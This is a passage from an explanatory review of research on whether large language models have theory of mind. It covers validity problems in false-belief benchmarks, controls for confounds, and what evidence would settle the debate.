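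Kosinski reports a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on his two types of task, and takes this as a sign that a single ability underlies both. The correlation is evidence of convergent validity, but not of discriminant validity. His 11 models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and most solved no tasks of either type. In such a group, scores on any two tests that GPT-4 passes and GPT-1 fails would be strongly correlated, even if one tested multiplication.

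*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for a more demanding standard based on nomological networks. A nomological network, a term from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is a set of stated relations between an ability, other abilities and observable behaviour. For example, researchers might predict that a model's score on false beliefs will be closely related to how well it recognises deception, and less closely to how well it keeps track of parcels. If the results showed the opposite, they would have to change their account of what the test measures. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) also examines whether the relations found in models' answers resemble those in human answers.

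*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers can't simply apply a theory of human abilities to models, because models and people are different cognitive systems. One of its examples is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues used to define general intelligence. The paper recommends working from the bottom up, starting with the models' own results. This avoids some human assumptions, but a researcher who finds a cluster of related scores still has to decide whether to call it theory of mind, and the only available concept of theory of mind is the human one.

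Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what else a test demands, such as knowing what "transparent" means, and include controls that test this separately. They also recommend checking whether the content gives away the answer. If someone moves Anne's fork from the kitchen to the bedroom while she is out, a model may predict that she will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Swapping the rooms would show whether this is the reason.

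Wording can also give answers away or mislead. Children usually watch puppets act out the Sally–Anne story and decide what to attend to, whereas a written version directs the reader's attention. One of Shapira and colleagues' stories introduces a false label with the words "Yet, confusingly", a cue that a puppet show would not contain.

Hu and colleagues also want tests of whether a principle carries over to new situations, and give AGENT, a 2021 benchmark, as an example. A program might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It is then tested on a scene where a character can go through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. The program should pass if it has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort, but will fail if it has learned only about bridges.

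How hard a test should be depends on its purpose. Before using a model to support people in distress, a company should check whether the model can handle long, confusing situations. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can represent a false belief at all should keep everything else in the test story as simple as possible.

### What would change each side's mind

Kosinski accepts that failing true-belief controls counts against a model, and he gave GPT-3.5 much less credit after adding these controls. But he argues that no study can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, just as seeing only white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones.

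That is strictly true, but a study can still put an upper limit on how often a model would succeed. If a model failed all 100 tasks in a random sample from a large and varied set, we could be 95% confident that it would solve fewer than about 3% of the whole set. Kosinski could still reply that the failures had another cause. He compares them to an intelligence-test question that poor children got wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was. This objection is fair when a model fails on a few altered stories, but weak when it fails repeatedly and separate questions show that it knows the relevant facts.

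Grzankowski and colleagues think it is reasonable to credit models with beliefs and desires unless there is good evidence against it. They mean this in a thin sense, in which a belief is an internal state that represents something and influences behaviour in the right way. They are much more cautious about consciousness. A sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would count strongly against crediting a model with an ability, but isolated failures would not.

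In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the story was changed so that the mother had died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although Noah built the ark. They have matched the question to a familiar one, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Failures on altered Sally–Anne stories may be mistakes of this kind, especially if the model corrects itself when asked to explain, as Claude did in de Haan and colleagues' study.

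Pang and colleagues are the most explicit of the sceptics about what would persuade them that models have theory of mind, which they don't rule out. They want to see success on unfamiliar kinds of task, simpler explanations eliminated, and several lines of evidence that agree. Ullman doesn't set a pass mark, but his argument implies that he would need evidence about how a model arrives at its answers. Hu and colleagues would need that evidence to show a computation similar to the one people use.

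Even with complete access to a model, the two sides might disagree about how similar to humans it must be to count as understanding people. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If a strict definition of belief required that discomfort, a model without it would have no beliefs, however well it reasoned. Researchers have to make the same kind of choice about theory of mind, because test scores can't establish which features of the human ability are essential and which are merely typical of people.
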